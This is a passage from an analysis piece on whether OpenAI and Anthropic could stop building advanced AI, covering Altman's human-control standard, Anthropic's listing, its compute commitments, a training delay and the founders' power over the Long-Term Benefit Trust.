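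They write that OpenAI has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position has an especially strong reason to want inspectors who can enter every laboratory, including its own. In November OpenAI gave its four outside evaluators much less access than Altman had promised.

Their strongest statement is that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Altman had already set a higher bar in September. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. That standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it would become a stopping condition if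 OpenAI named who must be convinced.

### Shareholders and the decision to stop

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay, and raised about $81 billion. Rotblat risked his reputation by leaving Los Alamos. Anthropic's leaders would have to give up far more if their reason for building lapsed, and much of the money lost would belong to other people.

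The prospectus shows this conflict. Anthropic warned investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Amodei wants the law to restrain that process before it becomes fully automatic. These positions are compatible because he objects only to full automation, but the company now has shareholders who profit from getting close to it.

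Anthropic must also pay for computing whether or not it trains anything. It has signed cloud agreements worth about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them. That is roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. But it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing, and could keep selling its existing models during a pause. It could therefore afford to stop training for much longer than six weeks.

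The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Shareholders cannot easily overrule the founders, who hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. This protects the company from investors who want it to go faster, but not from the founders' own interest in the share price.

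Anthropic had planned for this problem. Vox reported that in 2023 the company was handing control of its board to a group whose members would have only a limited financial stake in its success. That group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, still elects most of the directors, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule it. So if the trustees decided that the reason for building no longer held, the people with the most to lose by stopping could overrule them.
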